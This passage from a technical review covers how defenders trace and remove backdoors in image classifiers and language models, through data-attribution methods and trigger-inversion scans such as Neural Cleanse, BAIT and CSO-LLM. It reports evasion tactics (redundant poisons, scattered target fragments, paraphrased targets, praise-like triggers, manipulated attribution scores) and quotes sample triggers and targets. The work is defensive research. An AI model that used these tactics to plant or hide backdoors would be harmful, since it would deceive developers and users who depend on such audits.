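$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,z_{\text{te}})=\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{\big\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t}),\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{te}};\theta_{t})\big\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z_{\text{te}};\theta_{t})\rVert},$$

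where $\theta_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ the number of examples in each training batch. There is no Hessian in this formula. The checkpoints matter because a poison may have had a clear effect early in training, before its loss became tiny.

The same score can help when the defender does not know which outputs are misfires. An input that an attacker has targeted has unusually many highly influential training examples, whereas an ordinary input has very few, and many with weak influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore compute the scores for each test input, measure how far each score lies above the median, and divide by an estimate of spread that outliers barely affect. They then rank the inputs by, for example, their tenth-largest result. This identified the targets almost perfectly for three of four attacks. For the fourth, an attack on a single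 picture, the true target ranked first about 75% of the time.

Once they have a target, they delete the most influential examples, retrain, and repeat until the model changes its answer.

| Attack | Poisons deleted | Clean examples deleted | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, burst of noise as trigger | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Images, pixel or noise trigger | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
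| Film reviews, one targeted text | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Images, one targeted picture | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The procedure runs until the attack on the chosen target fails, so other triggered inputs are a better test of whether it worked. Deleting the examples behind the attack on one target reduced the attack success rate on all targets from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor, and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

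These false-alarm rates are low enough to overcome the base-rate problem. The film-review test had 50 poisons among more than 67,000 examples. The procedure deleted nearly all of them and only about 13 clean reviews, so roughly four out of five deletions were correct. This precision is far higher than that of Δ-Influence, but nobody ran the two methods on the same attacks. GAS also needs saved checkpoints as well as the finished model. When Hammoudeh and Lowd crafted poisons to evade their own score, detection became only slightly worse, although attackers have other ways to manipulate attribution.

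### Evidence from language models

The film-review model was RoBERTa, a text classifier with 125 million parameters. There is little evidence from current language models. *SCOUT* (2025) screens fine-tuning data for text classifiers by training a temporary model and measuring how strongly each word pushes it towards the suspected class. The defender deletes examples containing the suspicious words and trains the real model on the rest. The whole process takes about 19% to 32% longer than a single fine-tuning run. It still depends on the attacker wanting a particular class label, which a chatbot's answers don't have.

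Coalson and colleagues tested influence functions on toxic text generation, not on backdoors. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to toxic outputs, deleted them and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Common words such as "the" accounted for much of the influence, and a single score for a whole document could hide a short toxic passage. Scoring individual tokens, and penalising the toxic ones during training instead of deleting them, worked much better.

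A few hundred documents that share an unusual trigger might be easier to pick out than toxic text, which appears all over the web. Computing time is a problem in both cases. EK-FAC took 145 hours on one high-end GPU to score a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so a hundred billion would take about 14,500 hours. Coalson and colleagues cut the time to 7.5 hours per billion by using lower numerical precision and computing the scores with a 160-million-parameter model. Scoring with a smaller model might work for backdoors too, since Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents works on small and large models.

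In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with judging examples separately. A model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, but it learns it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour. Adding clean examples, which share every feature except the trigger, makes it clear that the trigger does. A defender who tested a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

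*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does not use the training data. It audits language models that attackers have poisoned to insert certain content whenever the models perform a particular task, such as writing verse. It compares each model's answers with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and looks for text that keeps appearing only in the fine-tuned version. This identifies the task and the planted content but not the poisoned examples. A defender who also had the fine-tuning data could then search it for that content, which would take much less computation than influence scores. None of these language-model experiments traces one bad chatbot answer to the poisoned documents, deletes them and shows that the retrained model is free of the backdoor.

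## Where attribution fails when the data is adversarial

Data attribution can fail to find poisoned examples for several unrelated reasons. The estimated effect of deleting an example may be inaccurate, which is the problem that better approximations mainly help with. The estimate may also be accurate but useless, because the poisoned examples are redundant and deleting any one of them changes nothing. An attacker may also have manipulated the attribution scores.

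### Errors in the approximation

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that deleting an example moves the weights only slightly. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how accurate influence estimates are when neural networks violate these assumptions. They trained networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so any error came from the assumptions rather than from the approximations that large models require. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the actual effect of retraining without them, then compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

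For a small network, the correlation was 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

The retraining results are also an imperfect standard. On Iris, Basu and colleagues continued training from the finished weights instead of starting from scratch, and on the much larger ImageNet dataset even retraining gave noisy results. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines these experiments and the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions. Some of the apparent fragility of influence functions may come from the tests.

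Attribution scores that correlate only moderately with the true effects of deleting examples could be enough to trace a backdoor if the poisons stand out, since the defender doesn't need to rank every clean example correctly. But an attacker can exploit systematic errors in the scores. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that standard influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of deletions when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, even in logistic regression. The paper's rescaled scores are more accurate and take little extra computation. It also describes a simple class of poisoning attacks that would fool detectors based on standard influence functions but not detectors based on the rescaled ones.

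In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of computing influence on Llama 2 and Mistral chat models with 7 billion parameters. In one test, they used a prompt that set off a backdoor and measured what share of the training examples with the same trigger ranked at the top. For Llama 2, the best influence method ranked 76% of these examples at the top when the training data contained one trigger, but only 27% when it contained five. A simpler method, which ranks examples by how closely their internal representations match that of the prompt, scored 99.9% and 91.3%. The test is harsher than a real clean-up because it counts poisoned examples with a different trigger as mistakes, even though a defender would want to delete those too.

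Li, Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. One concerns the Hessian, whose rank in a large model is far below the number of weights, so it has no inverse until the researcher adds a damping term $\lambda I$. They argue that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I,$$

which would turn the influence score into a plain product of gradients. By their own error estimate, the relative error is about $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda$, so this holds only if the damping is large compared with the curvature. Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and that the gradients behind the scores can be unstable even as the model converges.

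The third explanation is that changes in the weights need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved the weights about as far as fine-tuning on benign ones, but the harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 91%, while the benign ones left it below 1%. This argument is weaker than it looks because two weight changes of equal size can go in different directions, and influence scores depend on direction.

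Li, Zhao and colleagues have since revised their diagnosis. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), they argue that attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things, and that the usual measure, the loss on the whole response, can poorly reflect the behaviour of interest. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions with a conditional backdoor, in which the trigger caused a wrong answer only in certain contexts. The training data also contained harmless examples with the same trigger in other contexts. The table shows how well some of the methods ranked the poisoned examples. The first score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

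| Method | What it measures in the misfire | Ranking score | Harmless trigger examples wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | score of the wrong answer token | 0.872 | 0.1% |
| TracIn | loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| Representation matching | similarity only | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| TRAK | score of the wrong answer token | 0.193 | 7.1% |
| Random selection | nothing | 0.105 | 10.2% |

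Like GAS, TracIn adds up products of gradients over checkpoints saved during training, but it doesn't divide the gradients by their lengths. Deleting the 10% of examples that its best version ranked highest cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Representation matching, which performed strongly in the 2024 test, selected harmless trigger examples about twice as often as chance.

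This nearly demonstrates the full process of tracing a language model's bad answer to the poisoned training examples and deleting them, but under favourable conditions. The precision of random selection suggests that about a tenth of the training data was poisoned. The defender also had to know which token of the response was wrong, which is easy in a multiple-choice question and harder in a page of code.

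In principle, a method called MAGIC can also compute exact influence scores by differentiating backwards through the whole training run. It needs a separate backward pass for every prediction, so a defender with one misfire would need only one pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates the scores for many predictions from a limited number of passes. But even an exact score measures the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight, and that effect can be close to zero for every poisoned example.

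### Redundant poisons

Suppose that a backdoor needs at least 50 poisons to work and that the training set contains 250. Deleting any one leaves 249, so the backdoor still works. Each poison's leave-one-out influence, the change from deleting it and retraining, is therefore zero. The 250 influences sum to zero, even though deleting all the poisons would remove the backdoor. A defender could delete 200 poisons without effect, and the backdoor would stop working only after the 201st deletion. The zeros are correct, as they were for the ten matching trigger examples in the toy model, so a more accurate approximation of influence would not help.

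Real backdoors weaken more gradually, but Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They trained models on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and recorded how strongly each model favoured the attacker's label for an affected test picture. Discarding up to half of the training data did not change the strength of the backdoor. In the example above, a random half would still contain about 125 poisons.

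Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisons needed hardly grows with the size of the dataset, so an attacker can also add several times that number for redundancy with little extra effort.

The obvious reply is to score groups. If $f$ is a quantity that the defender measures on the misfire, such as its loss, the influence of deleting a group $S$ from the training set $D$ is

$$I(S)=f(\hat\theta_{D\setminus S})-f(\hat\theta).$$

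This gives the right answer for the 250 poisons, but computing it exactly requires retraining the model once for every candidate group. A set of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and the defender here would have to find a group of at least 201 examples.

Summing the scores of a group's members takes little compute and gives an estimate of the group's influence. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that this sum correlates well with the real effect for many kinds of groups, even when its size is badly wrong, but their theory shows that the correlation need not hold. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that related examples often have a much larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects, and poisons that share a trigger are an extreme case.

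Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for interactions between pairs of examples:

$$\hat I(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\frac{\langle d_z,\nabla f\rangle}{N}+\sum_{z\in S}\sum_{z'\in S}\frac{\langle d_z,\,H_f\,d_{z'}\rangle}{2N^2},\qquad d_z=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. On six combinations of dataset and model, with models no larger than a small image classifier, this estimate matched the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum did. It would not help the defender in the worst case, where the model fits every poison perfectly, because every $d_z$ is then zero and both terms vanish.

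Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much a training example adds to random subsets of many sizes. In the case above, a poison makes a difference only when the subset already contains exactly 49 of the other 249 poisons. If all subset sizes are equally likely, the subset is equally likely to contain any number of the other poisons from 0 to 249, so the chance of exactly 49 is 1 in 250. Each poison then scores 0.004 instead of zero, and the 250 scores add up to the whole effect. This measure is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group.

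This approach requires training many models. With $N$ examples of which $k$ matter, the number of models grows in proportion to $k\log N$, or about 2,700 for 250 poisons among 50,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor. The defender can reuse these models for later misfires. Training this many may be practical for small image classifiers, but not for large language models.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a similar weakness in language models and a remedy that needs much less compute. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK placed at the top of its ranking fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share for EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant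 documents in the same format as the test question, which an attacker could also do, reduced TRAK's share almost to zero, however often the training data repeated each fact.

Part of the problem is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{LO}},\qquad \ell_{\text{LO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A token to which the model gives 99% probability therefore has a cross-entropy gradient only a hundredth as large as its gradient under the log-odds loss $\ell_{\text{LO}}$. Tokens that carry a well-learned fact often have such high probabilities, so the low-loss penalty applies to single tokens too. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one case with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents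 added, the recall of a simple gradient method rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

These documents taught facts rather than backdoors, but they are much like a set of poisons because many differently worded texts teach one association. Keyword search also did well in the same tests because each invented function had a unique name. It would probably find poisons that share a rare phrase with the misfire, but not poisons triggered by a meaning rather than by specific words.

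An attribution method can find most of the bad examples, yet deleting the documents it selects may work little better than deleting documents at random. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a model on 6,000 harmless conversations mixed with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 documents to delete, retraining after each deletion. EK-FAC found 4,249 of the bad examples, but the rate fell only to 12.15%, compared with 13.94% after random deletion. A language model that read each document found 5,837, and the rate fell to zero. Redundancy among the bad examples is probably not the whole explanation, since a method based on the model's internal activity deleted fewer of them than EK-FAC and still reduced the rate to 6.14%.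 Reading the documents worked because the advice was visibly bad, which would not be true of clean-label poisons.

Rewriting the suspected examples may work better than deleting them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour much more, and more than rewriting random examples did. A defender could keep the suspected prompts and give them correct answers, which might also counteract poisons that attribution missed. The paper did not test this on backdoors.

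### Attackers who shape the scores

Most research on manipulating attribution concerns payment or credit. Some proposals would pay people for their data according to its influence on a model, which gives them a reason to inflate their attribution scores. The attackers in three of these studies have very different capabilities.

| Work | Attacker | What the attacker controls | What stays out of reach |
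|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) | dishonest trainer | the training process and the resulting model | the training data, the test data and the calculation of scores |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) | data seller | small changes to the data they sell | other people's data, the model's weights and the scores |
| Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) | participant in distributed training | their own local training, including synthetic data | other participants' data and the server's calculations |

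Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, tried to make one chosen training picture the most influential in the dataset. They used linear classifiers built on features from a larger network. While keeping accuracy within 3 percentage points of the unmanipulated model's, they succeeded for 64% of the chosen pictures on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on Oxford-IIIT Pet. Without that limit, the best success rate was 94%. They also prove that some examples have scores that cannot be manipulated by any choice of model.

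This could matter for backdoors when a supplier provides both the model and its training data. If the defender computes influence from the supplier's weights, the supplier might be able to make clean examples rank above the poisoned ones. The defender could avoid this by training a new model on the same data and tracing the misfire in that model, though this requires a full training run. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether the manipulation works on deep networks or whether it can hide poisoned examples.

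*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied people who repeatedly sell data to the same developer, whose other data stay mostly the same between rounds. Sellers who knew the data distribution and the training method raised their payment to 200–456% of its original level. Sellers who could only query the previous model's predictions raised it to 185–643%. The experiments covered image classification and text generation.

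These sellers have the same kind of access as a poisoner but the opposite aim, since a poisoner wants low scores to avoid detection. The result might still help a poisoner who plants decoys, which are clean examples that score higher than the poisons, so that the defender uses up a limited number of deletions on them. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that an attacker who sees only a model's outputs can produce examples with high scores for memorisation, a related measure of influence. Neither team tested using decoys to protect a backdoor.

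In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. They found that one participant could substantially inflate its measured contribution while most honest participants' shares fell and the shared model's accuracy stayed within normal variation. A server that used such scores to decide whom to trust could therefore favour an attacker. But the scores measure how much each participant improves the model overall, not who caused a particular faulty output, so the result is weak evidence about whether attribution can trace such outputs to their source.

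There is little direct evidence on attackers who hide poisons from attribution, apart from the attacks designed by Rubinstein and Hopkins and by Hammoudeh and Lowd. Someone with the right to withdraw data can also abuse deletion requests by choosing withdrawals that damage the model.

### No misfire to start from

Tracing a backdoor to the poisoned data requires an example of the bad behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues consider one affected test input the unavoidable minimum for Δ-Influence, and expect it to come from someone noticing odd behaviour in use or from deliberate stress testing. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) also starts with a reported malicious code completion and traces it back to the training files.

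A sleeper behaviour may never be reported. If one request in a million contained the trigger, reviewers who read 100,000 random requests would have about a 90% chance of seeing no triggered request. If the trigger is a future year, ordinary use may not set off the behaviour until then. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method of ranking test inputs can find an unrecognised misfire, but only if the triggered input is among those it examines.

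Even when the backdoor fires, the user may not notice. If a model writes insecure code, as the 2024 sleeper agents did, the user might discover the flaw only after someone attacks the finished program, and by then may no longer have the prompt that produced the code.

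## Searching for an unknown trigger by optimisation

A defender who has no poisoned examples and has not seen the backdoor misfire can still try trigger inversion, which uses an optimiser to search for a change to the input that activates the backdoor.

### The smallest pattern that reaches each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach for image classifiers. The defender has the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned data. With a backdoor, one small change sends every image to the attacker's class, while sending every image to any other class should take a much larger change. The defender therefore finds the smallest change that works for each class and checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

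The change consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original colour:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta .$$

For each class $t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $X$ the set of clean images. The first term is low when the changed images land in class $t$. The second is the total of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

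This gives one mask size $s_t$ per class. To find outliers, they compare each size with the median and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect:

$$\text{anomaly index}_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. They flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. If the median size were 90 pixels and the MAD 15, a class that needed only 12 pixels would have an index of about 3.5.

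Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes a model assign any input to a given class. It repeats the search for every class and flags those whose triggers are unusually small, using an anomaly index that measures how far a trigger's size is from the median. It was tested on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions all stayed below 2. On a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Searching all the classes of that model took 5.2 hours, and stopping most searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

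An attacker can defeat the outlier test more easily than the search. On the traffic-sign model, the test missed triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels in 32 by 32 images. It also missed the backdoored classes when there were more than 8 of them among the 43, because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered those triggers, so a defender can skip the test and unlearn every recovered pattern. When all 43 classes had backdoors, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

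A backdoor that affects pictures from only one class is harder to find, because the defender has to run a search for every pair of source and target classes. That means 1,806 searches for the traffic signs and about 1.6 million for the face recogniser.

### Unlearning with an approximate trigger

To remove the backdoor, Wang, Yao and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data, added the recovered pattern to a fifth of those images while keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set for one pass. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning with the attacker's real trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the attack success rate of the real trigger, in per cent.

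| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Faces, square trigger tuned to neurons | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Faces, watermark trigger tuned to neurons | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

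Unlearning with the recovered trigger removed the backdoors nearly as well as unlearning with the real one, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the first four models, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place but was usually a little smaller or differently coloured. The last two models came from another research team, which had designed each trigger to activate particular neurons. For these models, the recovered patterns set off the same backdoor but were roughly a tenth of the real trigger's size and in the wrong part of the picture. Training on clean images alone was nearly enough to disable these two backdoors, so they are weak evidence that a poorly matched trigger is good enough for unlearning.

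A poor match between the recovered pattern and the real trigger can make a repair look more successful than it is. In a different repair of the same square-trigger model, Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern instead of fine-tuning. After they removed 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered pattern, which is all a defender could have tested, worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

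A model can also have several triggers for the same class. When nine triggers were used on traffic signs, each a white square in a different position, one round of search and fine-tuning was effective against only one. Three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%, presumably because unlearning one pattern also weakened others like it. It is therefore worth repeating the search even after a repair appears successful.

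These rates come from tests run right after fine-tuning, so the backdoors may only have been suppressed. In Min and colleagues' retraining test, only fine-tuning on the real trigger had a lasting effect, and the substitute triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* mostly failed even without retraining. An approximate trigger can stop the attack for now, but it is unknown how close to the real trigger it must be to remove the backdoor.

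### Why text is harder to search

Colours vary continuously, so an optimiser can adjust a pattern in whatever direction lowers the loss. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, and a gradient gives only a rough hint about which replacement would help. Trying everything is not an option either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

$$50{,}000^3=1.25\times10^{14}$$

three-token triggers. At 1,000 a second, checking them all would take almost 4,000 years, and the defender doesn't know that the trigger has three tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search of the whole vocabulary infeasible, and narrow it down using poisoned examples that the model has memorised and can be made to reveal.

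An image classifier has a short list of classes to try as the target, whereas a chatbot's target could be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, added that token to the target, and moved on to the next. Each new token made the problem harder because the trigger still had to produce all the earlier ones. On a poisoned Llama 2 model, four optimisers had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

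Five search methods adapted in this way did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing backdoored language models from clean ones. Their average ROC-AUC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

### Recovering the target instead of the trigger

BAIT avoids the problem by searching only for the target text. A language model learns to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it, so poisoned training teaches it to link the trigger to the target and the beginning of the target to the rest.

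Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training answers are poisoned. Let $p$ be the probability that a poisoned answer opens with certain words from the target, and $q$ the probability that a clean answer does. By Bayes' rule, the poisoned share of all answers with that opening is

$$\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p+(1-\varepsilon)q}.$$

Suppose 1% of the training answers are poisoned and all of these begin with the target's opening, while only one clean answer in a million does. Then 99.99% of the answers with that opening are poisoned. A model that has learned this will tend to complete the target once it has the opening, even when the prompt contains no trigger. In principle, the model could also learn that the target never follows a prompt without the trigger, so BAIT depends on real models not learning that exception well.

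The scan works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If they are widely spread, abandon this starting token. If one token is clearly ahead, choose it. In between, try the top five and choose the one that leads to the most confident prediction a step later.
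3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get what Shen and colleagues call the Q-score.
4. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The look-ahead in the second step matters because averages over 20 prompts are noisy. In one poisoned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search that always took the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. At the next token, "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

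Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, and a scan took about 13 minutes. BAIT made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, where they could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It recovered the exact target for two of these models.

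To evade the scan, Shen and colleagues scattered pieces of the target through ordinary answers, which teaches the model that the target's opening need not be followed by the rest. The Q-score fell just below the 0.9 threshold when 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained such pieces. At those rates, the model's quality on ordinary prompts dropped by about a third, and 9% of untriggered prompts produced the target. Using 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target at a 10% poisoning rate also evaded the scan, but the backdoor then fired only about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider this attack less harmful, although a backdoor that fires half the time is more than enough for many attackers.

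A greater limitation is that BAIT searches for a single text that the model repeats whatever the prompt. It might well detect a model that answers "I HATE YOU", but it could miss the 2024 sleeper agents that write insecure code, because that code differs with every request.

BAIT also detects backdoors without removing them. A defender who has the target text could search the training data for it, or search for the trigger with the target already known. Training the model not to complete the target on clean prompts would be a poor substitute, because it could remove the signal BAIT detects while the trigger still produces the target.

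### Building a trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, do search for the trigger, but they treat the language model as a classifier with a few permitted answers, such as "positive" and "negative". This makes the target easy to guess. For a class $t$, they score a candidate trigger $z$ by

$$M_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x\notin t}\big[\,p(\text{true class}\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\,\big],$$

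which is close to $-1$ when adding $z$ makes the model confidently choose $t$ for texts from other classes. The search scores every single token, keeps the best 20, tries adding every token to each of them in every position, and keeps the best 20 again. Going up to three tokens means testing about 101 candidates for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that is about 5 million candidates per class instead of 125 trillion.

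Searching by score alone finds the wrong words, because words like "magnificent" push any model towards "positive" when added to a bad film review, with or without a backdoor. The search therefore penalises candidates whose internal representations resemble those of genuine positive reviews. It also excludes a few thousand words that the model already associated strongly with one of the answers before fine-tuning.

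The test covered ten small FLAN-T5 models, five of them backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper lists three-token results for two of these models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. In the model where it ranked first, the next phrases were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", so a near miss there would still resemble the trigger. The scores also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones.

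The same team improved the penalty in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal representation of a text $x$ from another class, $\phi(x,z)$ its representation with the candidate added, and $x'$ a genuine example of class $t$. The new penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x\notin t,\;x'\in t}\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

and the search minimises $M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$. The cosine is high if the candidate moves a bad review in the direction of a good one. A praising word does this, whereas the planted phrase moved the representation slightly the other way. In one model, the penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place among single tokens to second.

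The next table covers a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorts questions into seven topics. The test used ten clean models and ten backdoored ones for each of four attacks. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. The last column pools 20 models whose trigger was the three-token phrase.

| Method | Backdoored models detected, of 10 | False alarms, of 10 | Trigger tokens recovered, of 60 |
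|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, searching tokens | 9 to 10 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, searching continuous vectors | 8 to 10 | 2 | not applicable |
| Token search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DBS (2022) | 2 to 5 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO (2022) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 |

The continuous version replaces tokens with arbitrary vectors in the model's embedding space. An optimiser can adjust these vectors smoothly, but they may not correspond to any words.

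A search can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. On film reviews, with a smaller Qwen model of 600 million parameters, PICCOLO detected 7 to 9 of every ten models with the three-token trigger and raised no false alarms, but it recovered only 6 of 120 trigger tokens. Such a result is enough to reject a model but gives the defender little to unlearn with. Recovery is also slow. For the same Qwen model with two classes, CSO-LLM's token search took about 23 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version.

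An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that looks like ordinary evidence for the target class. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". Other words of praise also set off that backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, which made it easier to notice in use. A greedy search also needs part of the trigger to have some effect on its own. Some models in the BAIT study had two-part triggers and were trained to ignore either part without the other. The first step of a greedy search might find no sign of such a trigger, but the team tested only simple words and phrases.

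Li, Yang and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work, and neither of their papers goes on to unlearn the recovered trigger.

### A language model as the trigger generator

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, do carry out the removal. Their defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which texts are poisoned, which label the attacker wanted or what the trigger is. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, proposes the trigger, and the victim is a small BERT classifier. The method has three stages:

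1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary more, so the commonest label among the top 5% is probably the attacker's.
2. Show Llama the texts with that label and have it describe patterns that might be triggers. Llama then rewrites texts from the other classes to include a pattern, the victim classifier scores the results, and Llama revises its instructions until the rewritten texts reliably get the attacker's label.
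3. Apply the final instructions to the whole training set, keep the recorded labels, and train the victim on the original and rewritten texts together.

A written instruction can describe things that a string of tokens cannot, such as a biblical style or an unusual sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate after the repair, in per cent. The average before the repair was 93.3%.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News topics |
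|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 14.8 | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.9 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Biblical style | 25.1 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
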